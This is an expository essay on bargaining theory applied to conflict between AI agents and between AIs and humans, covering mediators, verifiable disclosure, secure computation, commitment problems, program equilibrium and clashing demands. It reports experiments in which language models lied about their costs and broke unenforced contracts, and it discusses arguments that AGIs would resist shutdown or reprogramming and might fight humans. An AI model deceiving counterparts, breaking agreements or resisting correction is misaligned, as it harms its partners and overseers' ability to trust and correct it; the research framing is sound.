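Suppose only A knows what it would get from a war, only B knows what it would get, and every pair of amounts that adds up to less than 100 is equally likely. If A's amount is high, B's must be low. A powerful third party could give each side the amount it claims, but fine both of them 100 whenever the claims add up to 100 or more. If A would get 40 from a war but claims 55, the lie succeeds three-quarters of the time. Otherwise the fine leaves A with −45, for an average of 30. Each side does better by being honest, nobody fights, and the third party can keep everything that peace saves.

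This works only if the two sides have to choose between talks and war before they see the settlement. Fey and Ramsay proved that if they can still fight after seeing it, no mechanism guarantees peace in this case, even if the third party can withhold part of the prize. Two AIs with no stronger power above them would face the same limit.

A mediator who can't punish anyone may reduce the risk of war. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compared a mediator, who can only make suggestions, with an arbitrator, whose decisions are binding. They found that the best mediator prevents as many wars as the best arbitrator.

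Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and war destroys 20 of the 100 in dispute. Evenly matched sides expect 40 each from a war, while a strong side expects 72 against a weak one, which expects 8. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's type expects 52.8, so it won't accept an equal split of 50. The best arbitrator gives a strong side about 67 against a weak one. A mediator can't arrange that split, because a strong side that knows its opponent is weak will fight rather than accept less than 72.

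The mediator instead meets each side privately and keeps what it hears secret:

- If both say they are weak, it suggests an equal split.
- If only one says it is strong, it suggests 72–28 about 79 percent of the time and an equal split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, it suggests an equal split about 31 percent of the time. Otherwise it quits, and they fight.

A strong side that hears "equal split" can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given how often the mediator suggests this against each type of opponent, fighting would bring the strong side 50 on average, the same as the split, so it accepts. Its average share against a weak opponent is about 67, the same as under the arbitrator. War occurs in about 25 percent of disputes under either the mediator or the arbitrator.

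If the two sides instead told each other their types, a strong side would always insist on 72 against an opponent that admitted being weak. Weak sides would then have more reason to pose as strong, and only a greater risk of war between sides that both claim to be strong would deter them. In this example, the best honest exchange of this kind leads to war in about 31 percent of disputes. The advantage of private meetings depends on what the sides are hiding. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from such meetings when the hidden information was about costs instead of strength.

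Capable agents might be able to write a mediating program that reliably keeps secrets and quits as often as it should. But the scheme also requires the two sides to fight once the program quits, which may be harder for capable agents. At that point they know that they are both strong, and each would prefer an equal split to the 40 it expects from war, so agents that were very good at last-minute deals would make one. But if weak agents expected such a deal, they would all claim to be strong, because only the risk of war deterred them from lying.

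## Verified disclosure and mutual inspection

Subsidies, quotas and mediators help parties who can't check each other's claims, but capable agents might be able to check them by inspecting each other's code and records. If B could prove that a fight would cost it only 5, A would have no reason to risk a low offer, and they wouldn't fight. But agents may not want to prove what they know, and even agents who know everything about each other can fail to agree.

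### Why silence gives a party away

Economists have a classic argument that parties who can prove what they know will end up revealing nearly all of it. Grossman (1981) made it about warranties and product quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers will assume anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. Economists call this process of disclosure *unravelling*.

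Suppose A and B have agreed to divide their 100 units according to A's best estimate of the odds. B's chance of winning a fight is equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent. B knows which it is and can prove it, but can't fake a proof.

If no type of B disclosed anything, A would estimate B's chance at 50 percent and give it 50 units. The strongest type would rather prove its strength and receive 70. Once it does, A knows that a silent B has at most a 60 percent chance, and 45 percent on average. The 60 percent type therefore gains by disclosing too, which lowers A's estimate for a silent B to 40 percent. The 50 percent type then discloses, followed by the 40 percent type. Only the weakest type has no reason to disclose, and A can infer its type from its silence.

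Nobody has to order B to disclose, and most of the weaker types would prefer that proof were impossible. Complete unravelling leaves no private information, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer rules out an efficient deal.

### When unravelling stops

The argument requires A to know that B could have proved its strength. Suppose half of all Bs can't prove their strength, whatever it is. A silent B might then be strong. In equilibrium, the three strongest types disclose if they can, the two weakest stay silent even if they could disclose, and A offers every silent B about 46. A strong B without proof would accept this offer if fighting cost it 25, but would fight if fighting cost it 20.

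Proof may also be expensive. If it cost B 8 units, the two weakest types would stay silent and receive 35 each. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that when A has some information of its own about B, a mediocre B has the most to gain from announcing good news, so announcing it can make B look worse.

B must also gain something from being believed, as it did when A divided the resource by the odds. It gains nothing when A makes a single final offer. In the earlier dispute, where B's cost was 25 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5, A offered 25 and every low-cost B fought. If all Bs proved their costs, A would offer each type exactly what it expected from fighting. There would be no fights, but A would keep the entire average saving of 6, so B would have no reason to give up even a small amount to prove its cost.

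B can do better by proving less. Suppose a third of high-cost Bs have modern equipment, and an inspector certifies any B that has a low cost or modern equipment. Only a third of certified Bs then have a high cost, which is too few for A to risk a low offer, so A offers 45 to certified Bs and 25 to the rest. Nobody fights, and on average B gains 4 and A gains 2.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which a party that proved everything would get no more than it could by refusing to deal. Under fairly general conditions, a party that chooses what to prove can do almost as well as if it had committed in advance to the best disclosure plan. But some equilibria leave it worse off than if proof were impossible. For example, if B's cost were high only 40 percent of the time, A would offer everyone 45 and never fight. If low-cost Bs began proving their costs, A would cut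 its offer to those that proved nothing to 25. B would lose 8 on average without avoiding any fights, since A would not have fought anyway.

### Disclosure on conditions

Sometimes a party can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example of this from work on war. B has a 40 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. A strong B wins 70 percent of the time, and a weak B wins 30 percent. As before, fighting costs A 10 and B 25. A makes a final offer of 5, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects. A makes this offer whenever the chance that B is strong is below 0.4/(0.4 + 0.35), or about 53 percent, where 0.4 is the difference between the two types' chances of winning and 0.35 is the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize.

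A strong B could let A's inspectors count its forces, but they would also find its weak point, which is equally likely to be in the north or the south. Without knowing the location, A wouldn't attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If A knew the location, it would attack, and B would lose, say, 15. A strong B that allowed inspection would receive an offer of 45 and then lose 15, leaving it with 30. It expects 45 from fighting, so it refuses inspection and fights.

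Unravelling fails here because B can't prove its strength without also revealing where its weak point is. Every type of B would like to seem strong, but a B whose weak point is in the north would like A to think the weak point is in the south, and vice versa. If B could prove only its strength, it would have nothing to lose by doing so.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B discloses only if A is already bound not to exploit what it learns. For instance, B could open its bases to inspection once A has committed to give B 50 if B proves strong and 10 if B proves weak, and never to attack the weak point. A strong B then gets 50 instead of 45, a weak B gets 10 instead of 5, and A averages 74 instead of 65. B's disclosure must be verifiable, because otherwise a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 50.

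DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, proved that agents with this ability can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided that each type expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst to it. Their theorem assumes that:

- Each agent can make its actions depend on the commitments the others have made.
- Each can prove its private information, and nobody can fake a proof.
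- Each can make its disclosure depend on the others' commitments too.
- All agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and can use a shared random signal that they all trust.

If one agent departs from the arrangement, the others tell it nothing and punish it. They need no court or mediator.

The theorem allows many deals besides the one above and doesn't determine which one the agents would choose. For example, B could demand a share equal to its odds, which would leave A with 54 on average. The theorem allows this deal because A would average only 44 if B always fought. But A averages 65 when it makes a risky final offer, so if A can commit to that offer first, it has no reason to accept B's terms.

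Putting the idea into software creates a circularity. If A's program discloses only when B's program would, and B's program checks A's in the same way, the checks could continue forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs avoid this by disclosing unconditionally with a small probability, which makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's largest payoff.

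### Letting copies do the inspecting

An agent that shows its code to prove its commitments may also reveal its private information. It could avoid this by keeping its private information and its strategy in separate modules and showing only the strategy module. For agents that can't separate them, Clifton suggests that copies of the agents inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain.

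In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside the box. They work out what each agent's commitments require and report the result. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's commitments don't allow it to disclose, the box deletes its contents. In the dispute above, the copies could establish that B was strong and report a 50–50 split without A learning where B's weak point was.

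The box doesn't make strategic decisions, so it needs less trust than an arbitrator. But both sides must trust whoever built it and be sure that each copy is faithful. In a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that share their programs and then each press a button. Unless someone verifies that the program really controls the button, a robot can show one program and act on another. A copy also contains only what the agent knows. If B's owner has misled B about the size of its army, A can read every line of B's code and still be wrong about B's strength.

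### Computing with hidden inputs

Cryptographers have developed *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest it could help implement their scheme. Two agents could use it to find out whether any price is worthwhile for both, or to run the secret-keeping mediator described earlier, without trusting any one person or machine with their secrets.

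Related tools enforce other parts of a deal. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme that works like a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a message without giving the receiver any information about it, and can reveal it later but not change it. A buyer and seller could use this to exchange sealed bids without an auctioneer. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how someone can commit to a set of rules and run them without revealing them, while still letting the players find out if the rules are broken.

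None of these tools stops a party from entering a false number. Suppose a buyer and seller securely compute whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and, if so, trade at the midpoint. A buyer with a value of 60 can still enter 40 to lower the price. The computation will be correct and private, but the two will miss a worthwhile trade if the seller's cost is between 40 and 60. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already assumes a perfectly trustworthy intermediary, so its limit on efficiency still applies when secure computation replaces that intermediary, if the agents can't verify the inputs.

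The tools become much more powerful when an independent source certifies the inputs. If an inspector signed a confidential report on B's forces, the computation could accept only the signed figures and release only the resulting split. B could also keep its weak point secret and still prove that the report put its odds above 60 percent, by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

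### Opaque systems and hurried rivals

DiGiovanni and Clifton regard their framework as an idealised standard that no current AI system or human institution meets. A neural network may have no separate module for its private information, and its commitments may be spread across a huge number of parameters. Agents from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. In some cases, inspecting an agent may not be enough to confirm that it has disclosed its real private information.

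The agents must also draw the same conclusions from what they see. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that Fey and Ramsay's results on peaceful settlement assume a shared formula for turning the two sides' strengths into odds of victory. Without one, two agents could inspect every weapon and still disagree about who would win. The costs of fighting make a deal possible despite some disagreement. In the dispute over 100 units, some deal is acceptable to both sides as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 135 percent.

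Rivals in a race may also lack the time to become inspectable. Suppose A and B have equal odds of winning today, but A would need a year to make itself inspectable, during which its odds would fall to 35 percent. A settlement based on those odds would give A 35, but it expects 40 from fighting now, so it fights. Both sides could agree to pause while they became transparent, but they would have to trust each other to keep that agreement before either could inspect the other.

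Truthful disclosure can also be manipulative if the discloser chooses what to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who picks the move with the best guaranteed payoff. In one example, the other player truthfully commits to one of its later moves. This makes a different option look safer to the cautious player and raises the other player's payoff from 2 to 3.

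### Ten language models with different amounts of information

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested whether AI agents do better when they know more about each other. They ran ten language models, among them GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market. In the main experiments, every agent in a market was a separate instance of the same model, with instructions to maximise its own gain. At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the full level, they also knew everyone else's exactly. The coarse level gave them a hint that depended on the market:

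- In trade, two agents exchanged units of two goods in up to eight messages. The hint was which good the other agent valued more.
- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated over one item in two, four or six messages. The hint was confirmation that a mutually profitable price existed.
- In double auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The hint was the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs.

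More information helped some models and hurt others. The table gives average gains as a percentage of the most the agents could have earned in total.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
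| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Double auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

One of the trading set-ups shows how knowing the other side's exact values can encourage an agent to overreach. A has two spare units of good X, which it values at 5 each, and values good Y at 95. B has two spare units of Y, which it values at 45 each, and values X at 55. If they swap two for two, A gains 180 and B gains 20. B would gain more by demanding both units of X for a single Y, in which case B gains 65 and A gains 85. If B knows only that A prefers Y, this demand is risky, because an A that valued X at 45 and Y at 55 would lose by accepting. If B knows A's exact values, it knows that A would still gain.

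The total gain falls from 200 to 150, but A and B can't both do better than 85 and 65 unless they can pay each other money. Some of the losses in trade may therefore reflect a different division of the gains rather than Pareto inefficiency. Full information also helped when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, it raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

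In bargaining, every agreement over a given item produces the same total gain, so efficiency depends only on whether the parties agree. With six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 percent. Erdogan and colleagues still recorded a worse result, because their score also rewards equal division, and under full information whoever moved first took most of the gain.

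Agents that knew only their own values or costs sometimes made false claims about them. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The seller later rejected a final offer of 26, which would have earned it 3.6, and neither side gained anything.

The auction losses are the clearest case of inefficiency, because the missed trades would have benefited both sides. The models' prices nearly always gave priority to the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids were often below the sellers' asks. Full information made every model ask for a higher markup over cost when selling, and made nine of the ten bid further below value when buying. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller's cost is 40. A seller who knows the 90 may ask for 80, and a buyer who knows the 40 may bid 50, so they lose a trade worth 50. The losses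 were greatest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain.

Full information removes the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, but the parties must still settle on one of many possible prices. If the buyer and seller in this example both name the same price between 40 and 90, neither can gain by changing it alone. But they can't agree on that price beforehand, so even two perfect reasoners could name different ones. The models' mistakes may have added to the losses, since Erdogan and colleagues ran them at a low reasoning setting.

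The auction can't show what agents would do if they chose their own disclosures, because the experimenters decided what information each agent received and allowed no messages, contracts or second attempts. Agents free to choose might reveal only the hint, disclose their values only after agreeing on how to set the price, or hide as much as they could. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to only one side of the auction, that side's share of the gains rose in all four models they tested. An agent therefore has a reason to learn the other side's values while concealing its own.

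Who receives the information may matter as much as how detailed it is. In another test with four models, a third instance of the same model proposed trades to maximise the total gain, and the two traders could only accept or refuse. With full information, this mediator came close to the largest possible gain in the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with the coarse hint. This is encouraging for schemes in which copies or a joint computation see everything and report only a deal. But the mediator also had a different goal and procedure from the traders, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the exact values from the traders.

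## Agreements that cannot be enforced, and ways to make them binding

Two agents can know everything about each other, both prefer some deal to fighting, and still fight because neither trusts the other to keep it. Long civil wars suggest that people do this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and resolve. Private information therefore does little to explain why they keep fighting.

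### A party about to grow stronger

Suppose a resource yields 100 units every year, and A and B have to agree each year on how to divide it. Either can instead start a fight, which permanently destroys a fifth of the yield and gives the winner the remaining 80 units every year. This year the odds are even, so each expects 40 a year from fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount, so a fight is worth 400 to each, while an equal split every year would be worth 500.

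Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year and stay there. A could then get 72 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less, whatever it promises today. That leaves B at most 28 a year. Even if A gives B the entire yield this year, B's total is at most 100 + 252 = 352. B expects 400 from fighting now, so it attacks.

| A's chance of winning from next year | Least A will then accept per year | Most B can get in total without a fight |
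|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 568 |
| 70% | 56 | 496 |
| 80% | 64 | 424 |
| 90% | 72 | 352 |

B attacks if A's chance of winning is going to rise above about 83 percent. In Powell's general condition, no transfer today is enough to prevent a fight if the amount that A can secure by fighting grows by more than the fight would destroy. Here that amount grows by 248 in today's terms, from 400 to 648, while a fight destroys 200, so B is left 48 short. For very patient parties, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. A rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to a fight if *d* is 0.2, and a rise of just over 2 points is enough if *d* is 0.02.

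A would pay the missing 48 out of other wealth, since peace is worth far more to it than a fight. It could also try to borrow the money, but the lender would need a way to make a much stronger A repay the loan.

The table assumes that A, once it is strong, takes only the least it would accept. In Fearon's version, A takes as much as it can without provoking B to fight. B would then attack now if A's chance of winning were going to rise above only about 58 percent. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack. Better information wouldn't help, because A and B already agree about the current and future odds.

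If A's chance of winning rose more slowly, to 70 percent next year and 90 percent the year after, A could let B have the entire yield for two years and 28 a year from then on. That is worth about 417 to B, so B wouldn't need to attack. A could also choose to limit its rise to an 80 percent chance of winning. It could then keep the peace by giving B 76 this year, and would end up with 600 instead of the 400 it expects from a fight. Fearon suggests that the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" between great powers can be understood this way.

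### Surprise attacks, arms and indivisible prizes

A similar problem arises when it pays to attack first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first in the example wins 65 percent of the time. Each side can then get 52 a year by attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both that much. An equal split would still be better for both than a fight in which either might strike first, but neither can trust the other to pass up the chance. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often this large. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals that will hold, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

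Powell adds the cost of staying armed. If A and B each have to spend 15 a year to deter the other, an equal split leaves each with 35. A fight is worth more, 40 a year on average, because the winner no longer needs an army. Disarming together would give them 50 each, but only if neither could secretly rearm. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war.

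Indivisible prizes raise the same difficulty, because a coin toss settles the dispute only if the loser honours the result. In the original dispute over 100 units, the loser of a toss gets nothing but can still expect 40 or 25 from a fight. Powell compares the toss to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't sue afterwards.

### AI capabilities that grow in jumps

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this analysis to humans and AGIs that have conflicting goals and roughly comparable power. Humans would be in B's position. He gives three reasons to expect the AIs' chances of winning to rise: more data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly as training increases, and AIs may speed up the development of better AIs. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, because rational parties may be able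 to keep the peace by bargaining when power shifts continuously.

He also argues that humans and AIs would have trouble compromising over power itself. If humans allowed an AI to improve itself a little, it would be a little stronger the next time they bargained, and if it accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker. But on Powell's analysis, small shifts like these needn't lead to war. In the example with patient parties, a single concession would lead to war only if it moved the odds by more than 25 points. Humans and AIs might therefore be able to bargain over self-improvement if it came in small steps that both could measure.

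The evidence for jumps in military power is indirect. Goldstein relies on tests in which larger models suddenly succeeded at tasks that smaller ones had failed. But he argues that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war, so a jump in scores may not mean a jump in power. One of his remedies is a cap on AI capabilities, which would work like A's decision to hold its chance at 80 percent. Both sides would need a way to check that the cap was holding, and every developer would have to respect it.

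States competing over AI could face the same problem with each other. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to that competition and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### Rights to make contracts and own property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal remedy. Under current law, an AGI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut down or reprogram an AGI whose goals only partly matched its own, and the AGI would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does.

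A treaty banning humans and AGIs from attacking each other would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach. Threatening AGIs with legal penalties would deter them little more, since they already expect to be shut down. Humans also couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting a right not to be shut down as AIs became more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harms, as corporations can. An AGI could then sell a cancer cure for computing time, and ordinary courts could enforce the deal because it is small.

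Many such deals would give each side a reason to keep the other alive. Fearon pointed out that repeated dealings don't make the gunslingers safe, because a dead opponent can't retaliate. But an attacker who kills the opponent also gives up all later gains from trade. If each side gains 10 a year from trading, with a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 100. Neither side will attack unless victory is worth at least 100 more to it than living in peace without trade.

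This argument weakens as an AI becomes more powerful, because it has more to gain from an attack and human work may become less valuable to it. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans may keep a *comparative advantage* even if AIs are better at every valuable task, because an AI can gain by leaving some tasks to humans and spending its own time on more valuable ones. That gives AIs a reason to trade with humans rather than ignore them, but it doesn't guarantee that trade is worth more than the land, energy and computers that AIs could take by force. If humans expected the gains from trade to run out, they would also have B's reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen, and see these rights as a foundation for further laws that would place duties on AGIs.

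### Programs that read each other's code

Software may be able to make promises binding without a court. In 2004 Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, each gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer that runs the programs enforces the deal. This solution is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single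 space will defect against each other. The programs that Barasz and colleagues built using provability logic avoid this weakness.

These programs run once, and the players can't replace them after seeing what happens, but a promise about future power has to last longer. If A's program committed A to accepting 50 a year, A would gain 22 a year by replacing it once A's chance of winning reached 90 percent. B can't tell from reading the program today whether A will still be running it next year.

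Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a more general result about commitments that depend on other commitments. It covers two-player games in which the players have no private information. They showed that a single set of simple commitment devices has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that meets two requirements:

- It is *feasible*, meaning that the players can produce it through some combination of actions, including random ones.
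- It is *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did its worst.

Nobody has to use the devices, since each player can still play the original game without making a commitment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can secure 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore implies that there is an equilibrium in which both get 3 and another in which both get 1. In a third, a coin toss decides whether the first player defects alone or both cooperate, so the first gets 3.5 on average and the second gets 1.5.

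The theorem guarantees only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and agents may still clash by committing to different equilibria. The preliminary paper *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) claims that a suitable protocol for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this result with the folk theorem. The parties would still need a reason to adopt that protocol instead of one they preferred.

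Private information limits what commitment can do. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only to outcomes in which no type of player would gain by posing as another type. Binding promises alone therefore don't remove the losses in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem; agents also need something like the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton studied.

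### Jointly built successors

A and B could also give up their separate power. Wei Dai and Clifton have discussed agents that build a successor to carry out a compromise. In the example, A and B would transfer their forces and claims on the resource to a new agent whose goal was to give each of them 50 a year. Any later growth in strength would belong to the successor, so A would have no forces to demand 72 with.

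The transfer is risky, because if A hands over its forces first, B can attack. A and B could reduce the risk by transferring their forces a little at a time, with each stopping if the other fell behind. By Powell's condition, patient parties in the example could tolerate a step that temporarily shifted the odds by less than 25 points. Each would also have to check that the other hadn't hidden a copy of itself or kept weapons back. And both would have to understand the successor well enough to be sure it would follow the treaty, since neither could correct it afterwards.

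### Language models with and without enforcement

A board game that Wyse and colleagues tested on language models gives some evidence about binding contracts. Players gave up coloured chips to cross squares, and scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip they had left. Each of the six models played both sides on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could reach the goal without help, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only one could.

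Without contracts, players failed to keep an average of 32 percent of their promises to spend chips on each other's later moves. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. Some players failed because they had run out of the right chips.

The players negotiated contracts before the first move, and the researchers tested three kinds:

- A coded contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and the game made the payments automatically.
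- A plain-language contract covered the same kind of promise, but another model read the negotiation and decided which moves it covered.
- A points contract transferred some of a player's points for reaching the goal to the other player.

Coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract and 46 percent with a plain-language one. Players with plain-language contracts made fewer additional trades and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade, even when it didn't cover everything they needed.

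On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's score, so the stronger player had little to gain by signing. Most models played each board only once under each kind of contract, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested newer models on contracts that nobody enforced. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol first negotiated catering contracts as customers and suppliers. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the deals failed to benefit at least one side. When prices and deliveries were very uncertain, the models often failed to find good deals, partly because they left out terms for what to do if something went wrong.

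To test whether the models would keep agreements, the researchers gave them 180 prewritten contracts to carry out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Contracts that were easier to fulfil didn't lead to fewer breaches.

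The models were instructed only to maximise their own payoff, and they had no future business to lose. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but often substantially reduced their payoffs.

The partner program didn't anticipate these breaches. A supplier that expected to lose the last payment would skip the last delivery, and a customer that expected this would withhold the payment before that delivery. If both sides reasoned this way back to the first week, they would never trade. Without enforcement or future business, agents that foresee each other's breaches could therefore do worse than agents that don't.

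## Incompatible commitments

Agents that can bind themselves to an agreement can also bind themselves to a demand. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that this can be an advantage in bargaining. A union leader who has publicly promised members a certain wage, or a negotiator with no power to change their instructions, can truthfully say that they can't accept less. The other side must then give in or get nothing. Schelling also saw the danger of *incompatible commitments*, where both sides bind themselves to demands that can't both be met.

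### Two demands for 60

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and conflict would destroy all of them. Each locks in a demand for 60 or 40 before learning the other's demand. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 equally.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Both get nothing |

By demanding 60 instead of 40, A gets 10 more if B demands 40, but 40 less if B demands 60. A therefore expects to gain from demanding 60 if it thinks the chance that B will demand 60 is below 0.2.

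In two equilibria, one party demands 60 and the other 40. Both are efficient, but A and B prefer different ones. In a third equilibrium, each demands 60 with probability 0.2. Their demands then clash 4 percent of the time, even though each has accurate beliefs about the other. Each receives 48 on average.

Now suppose each believes there is only a 0.1 chance that the other will demand 60. Each expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and they always clash. Each has reasoned correctly from a false belief about the other.

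Agents can clash in equilibrium even if they know each other's strategies. Mistaken beliefs can do far more damage, but agents could avoid it by predicting each other well enough. Repeated dealings would also help, because the agents would soon notice that they kept clashing, but they have no such chance in a single decisive dispute.

Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Each owner prefers a different time, but would rather meet at the other's time than not at all. Each expects the other to submit a program that gives way to one that always insists on its owner's preferred time. Both therefore submit programs that always insist, and the owners never meet.

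### Why stronger commitments can do more harm

Crawford published a formal model of Schelling's idea in 1982. Two bargainers each decide whether to try to commit themselves to a demand. Each then privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, and decides whether to. If both would lose too much, neither backs down and they reach no deal. Crawford showed that rational bargainers may knowingly take this risk.

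A simpler version shows how the strength of commitments matters. Suppose A and B can each try to commit to demanding 60, and both can see whether an attempt has held. If only one attempt holds, whoever made it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither holds, they get 50 each, and if both hold, they get nothing.

| Chance that an attempt holds | How often each party tries in equilibrium | Clashes in equilibrium | Clashes if both always try |
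|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | Always | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | Always | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% of the time | 4% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% of the time | 4% | 100% |

When attempts to commit hold less than 20 percent of the time, each party does best by trying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither could commit. When commitments are stronger, the parties need to try less often. The equilibrium column applies when each correctly judges how often the other will try. If both underestimate this and always try, clashes become much more common as commitments get stronger.

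Credibility therefore makes high demands more tempting, as Clifton warned about threats, and removes the chance to back down when both parties have made such demands. Pei (2025) notes in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* that people commit themselves by burning bridges or making public announcements. They can sometimes still back down if they accept a loss. In Pei's model, a clash destroys only the current period's surplus, and the parties can bargain again in the next. An AI that has handed its resources to a successor with a fixed demand may not be able to back down or bargain again.

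### Pretending to be stubborn

Even parties who are free to back down may delay agreement if each might be mistaken for one who can't. Abreu and Gul (2000) studied bargainers who each have a small chance of being stubborn, meaning they will never accept less than a fixed share. A flexible party can gain by imitating a stubborn one.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a party that insists on 60 forever. If both are flexible, both still demand 60 and wait. A party that gives in gets 40 immediately, so at 10 percent annual interest, it loses 4 units for each year it waits. If the other side gives in first, it gets 20 more. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side gives in at a rate of at least 20 percent a year, and in equilibrium each side gives in at that rate. Half of all disputes last longer than about 21 months, and a flexible party may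 hold out for up to 23 years. After discounting for delay, a flexible party gets 40 on average, the same as if it had given in at once.

Faster offers don't change these figures. Abreu and Gul showed that once the parties can make offers frequently, the outcome depends on how patient they are, what they demand and how likely they are to be stubborn, and not on the details of the bargaining procedure.

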